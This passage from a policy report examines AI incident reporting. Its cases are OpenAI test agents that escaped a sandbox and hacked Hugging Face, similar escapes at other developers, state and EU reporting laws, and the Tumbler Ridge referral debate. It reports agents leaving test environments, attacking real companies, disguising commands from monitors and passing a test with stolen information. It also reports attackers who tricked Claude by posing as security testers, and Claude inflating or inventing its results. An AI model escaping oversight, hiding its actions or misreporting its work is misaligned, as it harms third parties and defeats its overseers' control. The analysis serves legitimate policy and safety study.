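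Hawley complained that the researchers had limited visibility into what led to the attack and what followed, and the terms of the review support his complaint. OpenAI limited them to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from July 7 or later. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also remove nonpublic information, although the researchers reported that they had noted any removal that was important to their conclusions.

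As a result, the public account of how OpenAI's staff handled the June 27 alert and the July 5 compromise rests on OpenAI's own reporting. The researchers also acknowledge in footnotes that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers. This affected some of their judgments about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

On July 25, Hugging Face CEO Delangue asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI's August report answered many questions about dates, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents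 and was less technical than Hugging Face's account. Defenders at other companies could therefore learn more from Hugging Face's report than from OpenAI's.

### OpenAI's new rules

OpenAI has since changed how it handles warnings. Monitoring systems now read the agents' written reasoning and actions and alert research and security staff, with a goal of doing so within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the people paged cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

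The second rule reverses the burden of proof. On June 27 the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, responders would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing. If the rule had also covered the July 19 alert, responders would have paused the test by about 1 p.m. UTC, more than an hour and a half before agents started reading the stored secrets.

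OpenAI paused its cyber tests after the July 5 discovery, then resumed them two days later without understanding what the agents had been doing. The decision to restart therefore matters as much as the decision to pause. OpenAI is writing a protocol that specifies which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model and who can make the main decisions, including pausing or ending the activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving a restart. If one person must approve a restart, that person has a reason to ask what the May and June teams saw.

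OpenAI's list of decisions does not mention telling the government. It makes a named decision-maker responsible for notices to affected parties, but only "where appropriate". A company can stop its own agents in half an hour and still take days to decide whether to call the FBI or CISA, and which one.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the monitoring was not running on the tests in July. But OpenAI improved the monitors to recognize this kind of behavior after the incident, so the comparison overstates their effectiveness. Staff had also received warnings in June and early July but let the test continue or restart.

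Stopping a test is less disruptive than most emergency decisions. Colonial's precautionary shutdown left the East Coast short of fuel, while OpenAI would lose some computing time and research progress if it paused ExploitGym for a false alarm. A company loses more when all of its work slows down. After the incident, OpenAI paused a major stage of training for its newest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. A company facing delays on that scale will be tempted to classify alerts as less serious, so it matters who sets the severity levels as well as who responds to the alerts.

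### Similar cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Other developers' models also got out of tests. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Axios did not report who had informed the victims. In September The Wall Street Journal revealed that Google's Gemini had broken into three other companies in separate incidents earlier in the year. *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies* (Geller, 2026) attributed those incidents to the same defects in testing environments that had affected the other three developers. Because the press made the Google cases public, the date of the news does not show when the three companies learned of the break-ins.

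In all these cases the developer was best placed to recognize its own model, and the victim was best placed to see the damage. A victim that does not know an AI developer is involved may investigate alone for weeks. The developer may treat an escape as an internal engineering problem if it does not know there is a victim, as OpenAI did on July 5.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review the investigations of the worst ones. Reviewers with broad access could examine staff decisions as well as model behavior, unless the company excludes those decisions from the review.

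## Which AI incidents must be reported, to whom and how fast

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already required developers of the most powerful AI models to report serious incidents to the state. The state's emergency office decided that the attack did not qualify. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on January 1, 2027. They use the same definition of a reportable incident, so a repeat of the attack next year could go unreported in all three states.

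### Four kinds of critical safety incident

California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's is the RAISE Act, and Illinois's is Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). All three cover companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Such a company must report any "critical safety incident". The text of the California law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

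- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or suffers injury as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring out that behavior, and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

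A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

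Every kind of incident on the list except deception is reportable only after it has caused harm. If nobody had yet been harmed, a developer would not have to tell the state that thieves had copied the weights of a leading model, or that it had caught a customer using its model to design a biological weapon. Emergency responders would want to know about both in time to act.

In California and Illinois, staff who assess or manage these risks may tell the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has no duty to report it. The company may not retaliate against them.

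### Offices, deadlines and penalties

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final text of the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on March 27, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives the Illinois act's effective date.

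| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer concludes, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
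| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority such as the police | Same | Same |
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Can the office pass reports to federal responders? | Yes, if it chooses | Yes, if it chooses | Yes, if it chooses |

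The 24-hour rule is the closest thing in these laws to an emergency call. The developer has to decide which authority is appropriate, as Colonial Pipeline did when it called the FBI first. But the rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so in most cases someone must have been harmed before a developer is legally required to warn the police that more harm is coming.

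In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, much as CIRCIA's does for cyber incidents. That makes it harder for a company to gain time by prolonging its internal investigation. The penalties are modest and apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although smaller frontier developers must also report. In each state, only the attorney general can sue.

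### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

Days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and concluded that the state laws arguably did not require a report.

Most of the definition clearly does not apply. The agents injured nobody, so the attack could not count as weight theft or loss of control under these laws. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed forms of catastrophic risk, but this one caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

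That leaves deception, which has three requirements. OpenAI would have had a duty to report only if the attack met all of them.

To meet the reporting criterion, the agents must have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this possible because the agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But the agents might have just used every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had hidden anything. The evidence became stronger in late August, when outside researchers invited by OpenAI reported that agents had disguised some of their commands.

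The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This requirement is arguably met, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

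Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest requirement to satisfy because an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. One could reasonably reply that the requirement concerns risk rather than the harm that occurred, and that the agents had escaped their developer's control and attacked another company, two of the behaviors the law lists. But a court would still want some reason to believe that a similar attack could kill dozens of people or destroy $1 billion of property.

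The developer makes this judgment first, often with incomplete information. Arnold and Llerena point out that a company may need to investigate to learn whether its model was deceptive, yet the purpose of a report is to get the relevant facts to the government. They would have simpler facts trigger a report, such as an unexpected event, a sign of advanced ability in biology or hacking, or a security failure.

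California's officials took the narrow view. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Snow spoke before the researchers published their evidence of disguised commands. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the legislature did not intend the law to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack.

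In this case a mandatory report would probably have added little. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on July 20 and told the public on July 21, two weeks before California's 15-day deadline would have ended on August 4. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not give a date.

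The law matters more when a company does not disclose an incident itself. Mission Local noted that in September, Reuters connected OpenAI to a previously undisclosed May incident in which agents had hijacked a German website. SB 53 did not require a report of that incident either.

### Attempts to widen California's law

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI proposed in August that SB 53 also cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to watch for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That wording would fit the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents downloaded private code. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, was amused by OpenAI's account of its past support for the law but welcomed the proposal. He wrote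 that policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before release.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, argues that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the annual review that the law requires is about which models and companies it covers, not how it defines a critical safety incident, and the emergency office can make rules only about accepting federal reporting standards in place of the state's. The legislature would therefore probably have to pass another law to change what developers must report.

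On September 18, Governor Newsom ordered California agencies to develop safety regulations for AI (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later, the state released its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

### The European Union's rules

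The European Union's AI Act is broader. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These developers must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

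A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns "without undue delay" into specific deadlines for a first report. These deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
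| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule suits responders better than a single report, because the first message can be short and the details can follow. It also sets a short deadline for reporting a cyber breach even if nobody is hurt, unlike the American states' rules.

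It is less clear whether the European rules covered the Hugging Face attack. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the exemption applied, though a regulator could answer that breaking into another company is no longer testing.

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78(5) of the Act allows the Commission and member states to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. They urge the United States to use this provision,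 which could help American responders.

### A proposal to report within 24 hours

Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, has proposed a different way to decide what counts as an incident. Its *Capturing and Countering Threats to National Security* (2025) asks developers to write a "national security case" for every frontier system they deploy. The case is a structured argument, made up of specific claims, that the system does not threaten national security. Any event that weakens one of those claims would count as an incident.

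Under a scheme proposed by Apollo Research, the developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours. If necessary, the agency would then coordinate containment across the government. For example, if a developer found that someone was using its system to help build a biological weapon, the agency might bring together specialists in AI security, biological weapons and pandemics. Afterwards, the agency could investigate the cause, demand documents and access to the system, and require the developer to improve its safeguards. Apollo Research modeled the scheme on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research.

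The main advantage is that the duty to report can begin before anyone is hurt. Suppose OpenAI's safety case for its ExploitGym tests had claimed that agents could not reach the internet. That claim was already false in late May, when one of its teams saw agents reach the internet. On June 27, the on-call staff had to judge whether strange behavior was alarming in a hacking test. Checking what they saw against a written claim would have been simpler. A report in either month would have reached the government before the agents attacked Hugging Face.

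However, the proposal as written covers deployed systems, and OpenAI was testing one of its models before release. The scheme would need to include internal testing to catch a similar case. Arnold and Llerena recommend the same for state laws, because companies often run their most capable models internally first, with fewer restrictions.

False alarms are a serious worry. Apollo Research acknowledges that too broad a definition creates needless work, while a complicated one takes so long to apply that attackers gain time. Its own definition has no severity threshold, so it could cover any new trick for getting around a model's refusals, since the trick weakens a claim about safeguards even if nobody has misused it. Users find such tricks all the time, and reports of them could flood an agency, as reports flooded postal inspectors during the anthrax attacks. The agency would need a quick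 way to sort them, perhaps by asking whether the danger is continuing and whether anyone outside the company is affected.

Developers could also write vague claims that are hard to weaken. Arnold and Llerena similarly warn that when rules depend on a company's own risk assessments and set no minimum requirements, the company has a reason to make those assessments less rigorous. Someone outside the developer would have to check that each national security case contained claims specific enough to be shown false.

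Confidentiality is easier to manage. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public records requests, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could sometimes submit anonymous, combined reports. Anonymous reports would work for research into trends, but in an emergency responders need to know whom to call.

The time it takes to write a report is a fair concern in the first hours, when the people who understand the problem are also fixing it. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against deadlines that leave no room for thorough analysis. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report after the event, but they would allow a relaxed timetable for incidents like the Hugging Face attack. That makes sense if the aim is to learn from the incident, but less so for the victim,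 who may still be looking for the attacker. A phone call within 24 hours would take an engineer a few minutes and could save investigators days.

### What an office can do with a report

The NIST slides define incident reporting as a one-way notice to an authority after the event, and incident response as containing the problem and recovering from it while it is happening. The state laws mostly create a duty to report, and the slides caution against assuming that such a duty can replace the ability to respond.

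A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and, in California and New York, whether the event involved the developer's internal use of a model. A responder would also want to know whether the danger is over, who else is affected and who can shut the model down. The developer may add information later but does not have to. None of the three laws requires the developer to warn the victim.

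SB 53 requires the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services to review the reports it receives and, starting in 2027, to produce an annual summary without company names. The law lets the office pass reports on but gives it no power to demand logs, inspect a company or order it to stop a test. The office does have emergency staff. According to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, its reporting portal is part of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the people who receive reports are close to people who deal with cyberattacks.

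New York's office is in a department that supervises banks and insurers, so it would have to call on others for any emergency work. Its advantage is the power to write rules, including ones that require more information after an incident. Illinois sends reports to its emergency managers and its attorney general at the same time, so one office can start a response while the other considers a lawsuit. Both states require large developers to register a contact person and two backups, whom officials can ask about unclear reports.

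All three states let their own officials decide whether and when to tell the federal government. The laws do not name the FBI or CISA or set a deadline for passing on a report. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and the developer's cybersecurity before sharing a report, while New York lets the office decide whether to consider those risks. In California, a report could arrive on the fifteenth day, and officials could then delay passing it on. By contrast, the FBI brought CISA into the Colonial Pipeline case on the first day.

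Large developers must also send each state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. These summaries could mention a near miss that did not qualify as an incident. New York may share them with other government bodies, but California's sharing clause mentions only incident and employee reports, and Illinois's mentions only incident reports. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because federal agencies are better equipped to judge a threat to national security.

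If Congress or a federal agency creates a comparable reporting duty, each state can let developers follow the federal rule instead. Federal responders would then receive reports first, but the emergency offices in California and Illinois might not receive them at all. New York would still require developers to send its office a copy at the same time.

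## When an AI company spots a dangerous user, and whether it tells the authorities

The state reporting laws mostly apply after an incident has caused harm. An AI developer may learn what a person intends much earlier, because customers type their plans and requests into its products. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each found a dangerous customer this way. Anthropic told the authorities while it was still investigating. OpenAI closed its customer's account and contacted the police only after that person had killed eight people.

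### A spying campaign run through a coding tool

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its tool for writing and running software, to break into other organizations. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. It published its account, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), in November.

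Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in, but Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work. The operators got around Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defenses and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic says it detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several a second, which no person could have done by hand.

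During its ten-day investigation, Anthropic closed accounts as it found them instead of waiting until it understood the whole operation. It also notified affected organizations "as appropriate" and coordinated with authorities. In its account, Anthropic does not name the authorities or say how many organizations it notified or when, so a breached company may not have heard until the tenth day.

The dates matter because closing the attackers' Claude accounts did not undo the break-ins, and only the victims could shut the attackers out. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams for longer operations, and in one example Claude had created a hidden account on a victim's system.

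An early notice would also have been less reliable. Claude often overstated its results to the operators and sometimes made them up, for instance by reporting stolen credentials that did not work. Investigators therefore had to check which of the successes in the logs were real. A company in this position can call a possible victim at once and admit that it is unsure, or wait a few days to confirm what the intruders took. Anthropic's account does not show which it did.

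### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's national police force, also polices the town. Officers worked at two scenes, a home and the local secondary school, according to B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, more than seven months before the attack. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported that the company had found the account through its abuse detection efforts and linked it to the "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered referring the case to the RCMP at the time but decided against it.

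The fullest official account is a letter from O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They closed the account but did not refer the user to the police because they had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

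After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users who return had missed. The company gave the account to the police on discovering it. An RCMP spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had contacted the force after the shooting, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

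Neither the letter nor the police statements describe what the attacker wrote, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reviewers misapplied the threshold or the threshold itself was wrong. British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for its policies and the details of the attacker's conversations, and in September ordered it to produce them. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

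The province's premier, David Eby, believes that a referral could have prevented the shooting. This is possible, because the police would have had more than seven months to visit the attacker, speak to her family and look for guns. But nobody has shown what they would have found in June 2025. Three days after the shooting, the RCMP was still reviewing its earlier dealings with the suspect and did not know where the main weapon used at the school had come from. In July, B.C. RCMP's *Statement on Tumbler Ridge criminal investigation and recent announcement* (2026) reported that the FBI was helping to analyze the digital evidence. The criminal investigation was still open, and a coroner's inquest was to follow.

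Anthropic could watch the crime happen on its own service and identify the targets, and closing the accounts removed most of the attackers' labor. OpenAI had only what a customer had written. Closing her account did nothing to stop her from carrying out an attack in the real world, and it left the company unable to see what she was doing until her second account was discovered. A ban without a referral therefore protects the company's product more than the public when the harm will happen outside the service.

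### How OpenAI changed its threshold

OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria by February 26, the date of O'Leary's letter. A referral no longer depends on the user discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, because a user may be about to commit violence without mentioning all three. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

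She dated the work with these experts to "several months ago", which suggests that it began before the shooting. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not answer when asked when the changes took effect. If they took effect before February 10, OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to accounts it had recently closed under the old ones. The letter does not mention such a review. Rechecking old cases would take little work compared with monitoring new conversations, and those users have already alarmed a human reviewer.

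Designing a threshold that catches one already identified attacker is also easy. OpenAI has not published how many other accounts the looser criteria would refer to the police, and whether the new threshold is workable depends on that number.

### Why an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms

OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a company has 300 million users and 300 of them, one in a million, are planning a serious attack. Its automated detector flags 99% of the attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Human reviewers then examine each flagged account and pass along 90% of the real attackers and 1% of the other flagged users.

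| Stage | Real attackers left | Other people left | Share who are real attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 300 | 299,999,700 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| After the automated detector | 297 | About 300,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 267 | About 3,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| After a strict threshold | 80 | About 30 | About 7 in 10 |

The detector's false-alarm rate is low, but it applies to nearly 300 million people, so false alarms far outnumber the 297 real cases. For half of the flagged accounts to belong to real attackers, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in a million.

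The last row adds a rule that reviewers refer only people who describe an explicit plan, assuming that 30% of the remaining attackers and 1% of the others do so. The police would then get about 110 referrals, most of them for real attackers, but would never learn of 220 of the 300 attackers. Without the rule, they would learn of 187 more attackers and receive about 2,970 more false alarms, or roughly 16 for each additional attacker.

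Whether 16 is too many depends on what the police do with a referral. Visiting 16 people to stop a school shooting may be justified if the visits are short and polite, but it may not be if officers arrive with guns drawn, especially when the person is suicidal or mentally ill. A police force that receives thousands of referrals could also miss the serious ones.

The real numbers could be better or worse. A detector that follows a user over weeks has more evidence than one that reads a single message, and OpenAI now looks for patterns across conversations. But reviewers working through 300,000 flagged accounts would be short of time, and if they referred 5% of the innocent users instead of 1%, false alarms would rise to 15,000. A company could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many people it refers and how often the police find a real threat.

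### What Canadian governments asked for

Four federal ministers met OpenAI two days before the letter and said afterwards that they were disappointed and expected concrete actions. At their request, OpenAI, which had no office in Canada at the time, promised direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also promised to improve its detection of returning users and to work with the government on its referral criteria. Eby called the changes "cold comfort" for the people of Tumbler Ridge. He argued that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds" and asked for one national minimum standard. Global News noted that Canada's privacy law did not require private companies to tell the police about troubling behavior.

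OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Solomon and Eby soon afterwards. Bélisle-Pipon (2026) argues in *OpenAI’s Bid to Avoid Regulation After Tumbler Ridge Is Working* that Altman was offering internal changes in place of government oversight.

In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which would regulate chatbots along with social media but would not set the standard that Eby wanted. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the service would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available at that moment, according to DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026). The user could still close the window without contacting the crisis service.

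McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) explains that companies would have to describe any procedure they have for referring users to the police and disclose how often they use it. They would not have to refer anyone. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, could publish guidance on when to contact the police. That guidance could become something like a common threshold, though companies would still decide each case.

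By December 5 a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left on the Safe Social Media Act and was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). Even if the bill passes quickly, its duties may take years to come into force because the government still has to write the detailed regulations.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI* (2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general began pursuing legal action against OpenAI in July over its failure to notify the police, and that in September she asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code. Several victims and their families have sued the company.

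### Privacy and over-policing

In *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) argued against extending an earlier online safety bill to chatbots. He said a chatbot conversation is more like a search, an email or a text message than a public post, because normally only the user and the company see it. The earlier bill had exempted private messages and did not require companies to search for most harmful content. Those exemptions followed a 2021 proposal that would have made platforms monitor their users and report quickly to the police. Critics warned that the proposal would encourage over-reporting and turn companies into agents of law enforcement. Geist would start with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them.

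A civil liberties group, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, makes a similar case against Bill C-34. In the Epoch Times article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions*, its vice president, Luke Neilson, predicts that companies facing large fines and vague duties will send doubtful cases to the police to protect themselves. The police would then see private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. Neilson also expects people to stop asking chatbots about crime, extremism or their own mental health.

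These objections have some force. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a review of the bill, lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, although a bill can engage a right without violating it. The false-alarm calculation also supports the worry about over-reporting, since a company that fears fines will choose the looser threshold. Misidentification also hurts people. After the shooting, members of the public wrongly accused a person in Ontario whose name was similar to the attacker's, and the RCMP had to clear that person publicly.

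The strongest reply is that the monitoring already happens. OpenAI scans conversations automatically and has staff read the ones it flags, so it would still be reading private chats even if it never called the police. This answers the objection to referrals better than the objection to Bill C-34, because the bill could require smaller services to start monitoring too. In a February memo to the government, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, Owen and Hayes (2026) called for bringing chatbots under the new law immediately and cited Tumbler Ridge as a real-world harm.

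Neilson's point about judges also has a practical answer. The company could give the police the person's identity, the reason for its concern and the name of someone to call, and preserve the conversation until a court orders its release. The police could then act on the information within hours, and a judge would still decide whether they may read the full conversation. After Tumbler Ridge, the police sought orders to preserve evidence held by social media and AI companies, according to a statement by Eby (Government of British Columbia (2026)).

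Some cases call for contacting someone other than the police. OpenAI can notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when it sees signs of acute distress, and in April it was planning to let adults name a trusted contact. A relative can do more than the police to help a lonely person with violent fantasies, but may also be the intended victim, as the attack at the home in Tumbler Ridge suggests.

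### Published policies and biological threats

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the company's procedure. Automated tools flag an account, and trained reviewers read the conversation in context. The reviewers can dismiss the case, close the account (a decision the user can appeal) or refer the case for a deeper investigation that scores the risk against set criteria. If the investigation finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies law enforcement.

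The policy does not say which agency the company will contact or how soon. A planned shooting is a matter for the local police, who can reach the user within the hour. If the user is in another country, the company needs a contact there before an emergency, which is why the Canadian ministers asked for one. Anthropic's report on the espionage campaign also names no agency, referring only to "relevant authorities".

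OpenAI's policy covers biological threats only through a general ban on weapons development. Its threshold for referral suits them poorly because a person trying to grow a dangerous bacterium may need months and may have no date or target in mind, so the risk could be credible long before it is imminent. Under a strict reading, reviewers would close the account and wait, as they did in June 2025. For weapons that could kill thousands, a company could drop the imminence test and refer any credible attempt to the authorities.

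The report should also go to a different recipient, because local police are unlikely to know whether a list of laboratory equipment is alarming. In the United States, the FBI would be the natural agency to contact first, since it leads terrorism investigations and has worked with health officials on suspected biological attacks since the anthrax letters. The company would also have to send enough of the conversation for a specialist to judge the science, which intrudes more on the user's privacy than reporting a threat does.

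## How the US government divided AI incident work in 2026

A company that reports a dangerous user or an escaped AI agent needs an agency that knows what to do with the report. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for adding AI to the incident response plans that government and industry already use. The administration expected AI systems to fail sometimes and wanted to limit the effects on critical services.

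The plan told NIST to work with AI and cybersecurity companies to bring AI into standards, response procedures and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" of portable tools that response teams take to a victim's site. Extending existing plans is quicker than building an emergency service for AI, and it lets responders keep procedures they know. But it also keeps the gaps in those plans, such as the one that left nobody in charge of the fuel shortage when Colonial Pipeline shut down.

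### Sorting the incidents

On May 14, 2026, NIST held a workshop on AI incidents for more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon 2026), by two NIST staff members, proposed sorting incidents into two categories. In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system itself, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its training data. In an AI-induced incident, the use or failure of an AI system causes harm. The paper's examples include a criminal who uses a model to help make a biological weapon, a state that runs hacking operations through many accounts, and a system that fails while helping to run critical infrastructure.

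Attacks on AI systems fit the older arrangements well because they are cyberattacks with an unusual target, and the FBI and CISA already divide that kind of work. The AI-induced category is less useful to responders, who organize by the type of harm. If someone releases a dangerous bacterium, the FBI and CDC respond whether or not a chatbot helped grow it. AI involvement helps them identify which company has the conversation logs, but it doesn't determine which responders to send.

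NIST planned to revise its cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI and to write separate recommendations for misuse and malfunction. In November it published a report on the workshop. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the report, lists future work that includes clarifying the responsibilities of the companies that develop models, the companies that deploy them and the people who use them. NIST cannot assign jobs to other federal agencies, but the President did so after Anthropic developed a model that alarmed his senior officials.

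### How the Mythos warning spread

*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a review by Horizon, which places technology experts in federal offices, describes the government's response to Claude Mythos, drawing partly on press reports. In April 2026, shortly before Anthropic released the model, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. On the day of the announcement, Bessent called together the chief executives of the largest banks. He described the model's abilities as a "step function change". The White House Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles, joined him in meetings with Anthropic about how to respond.

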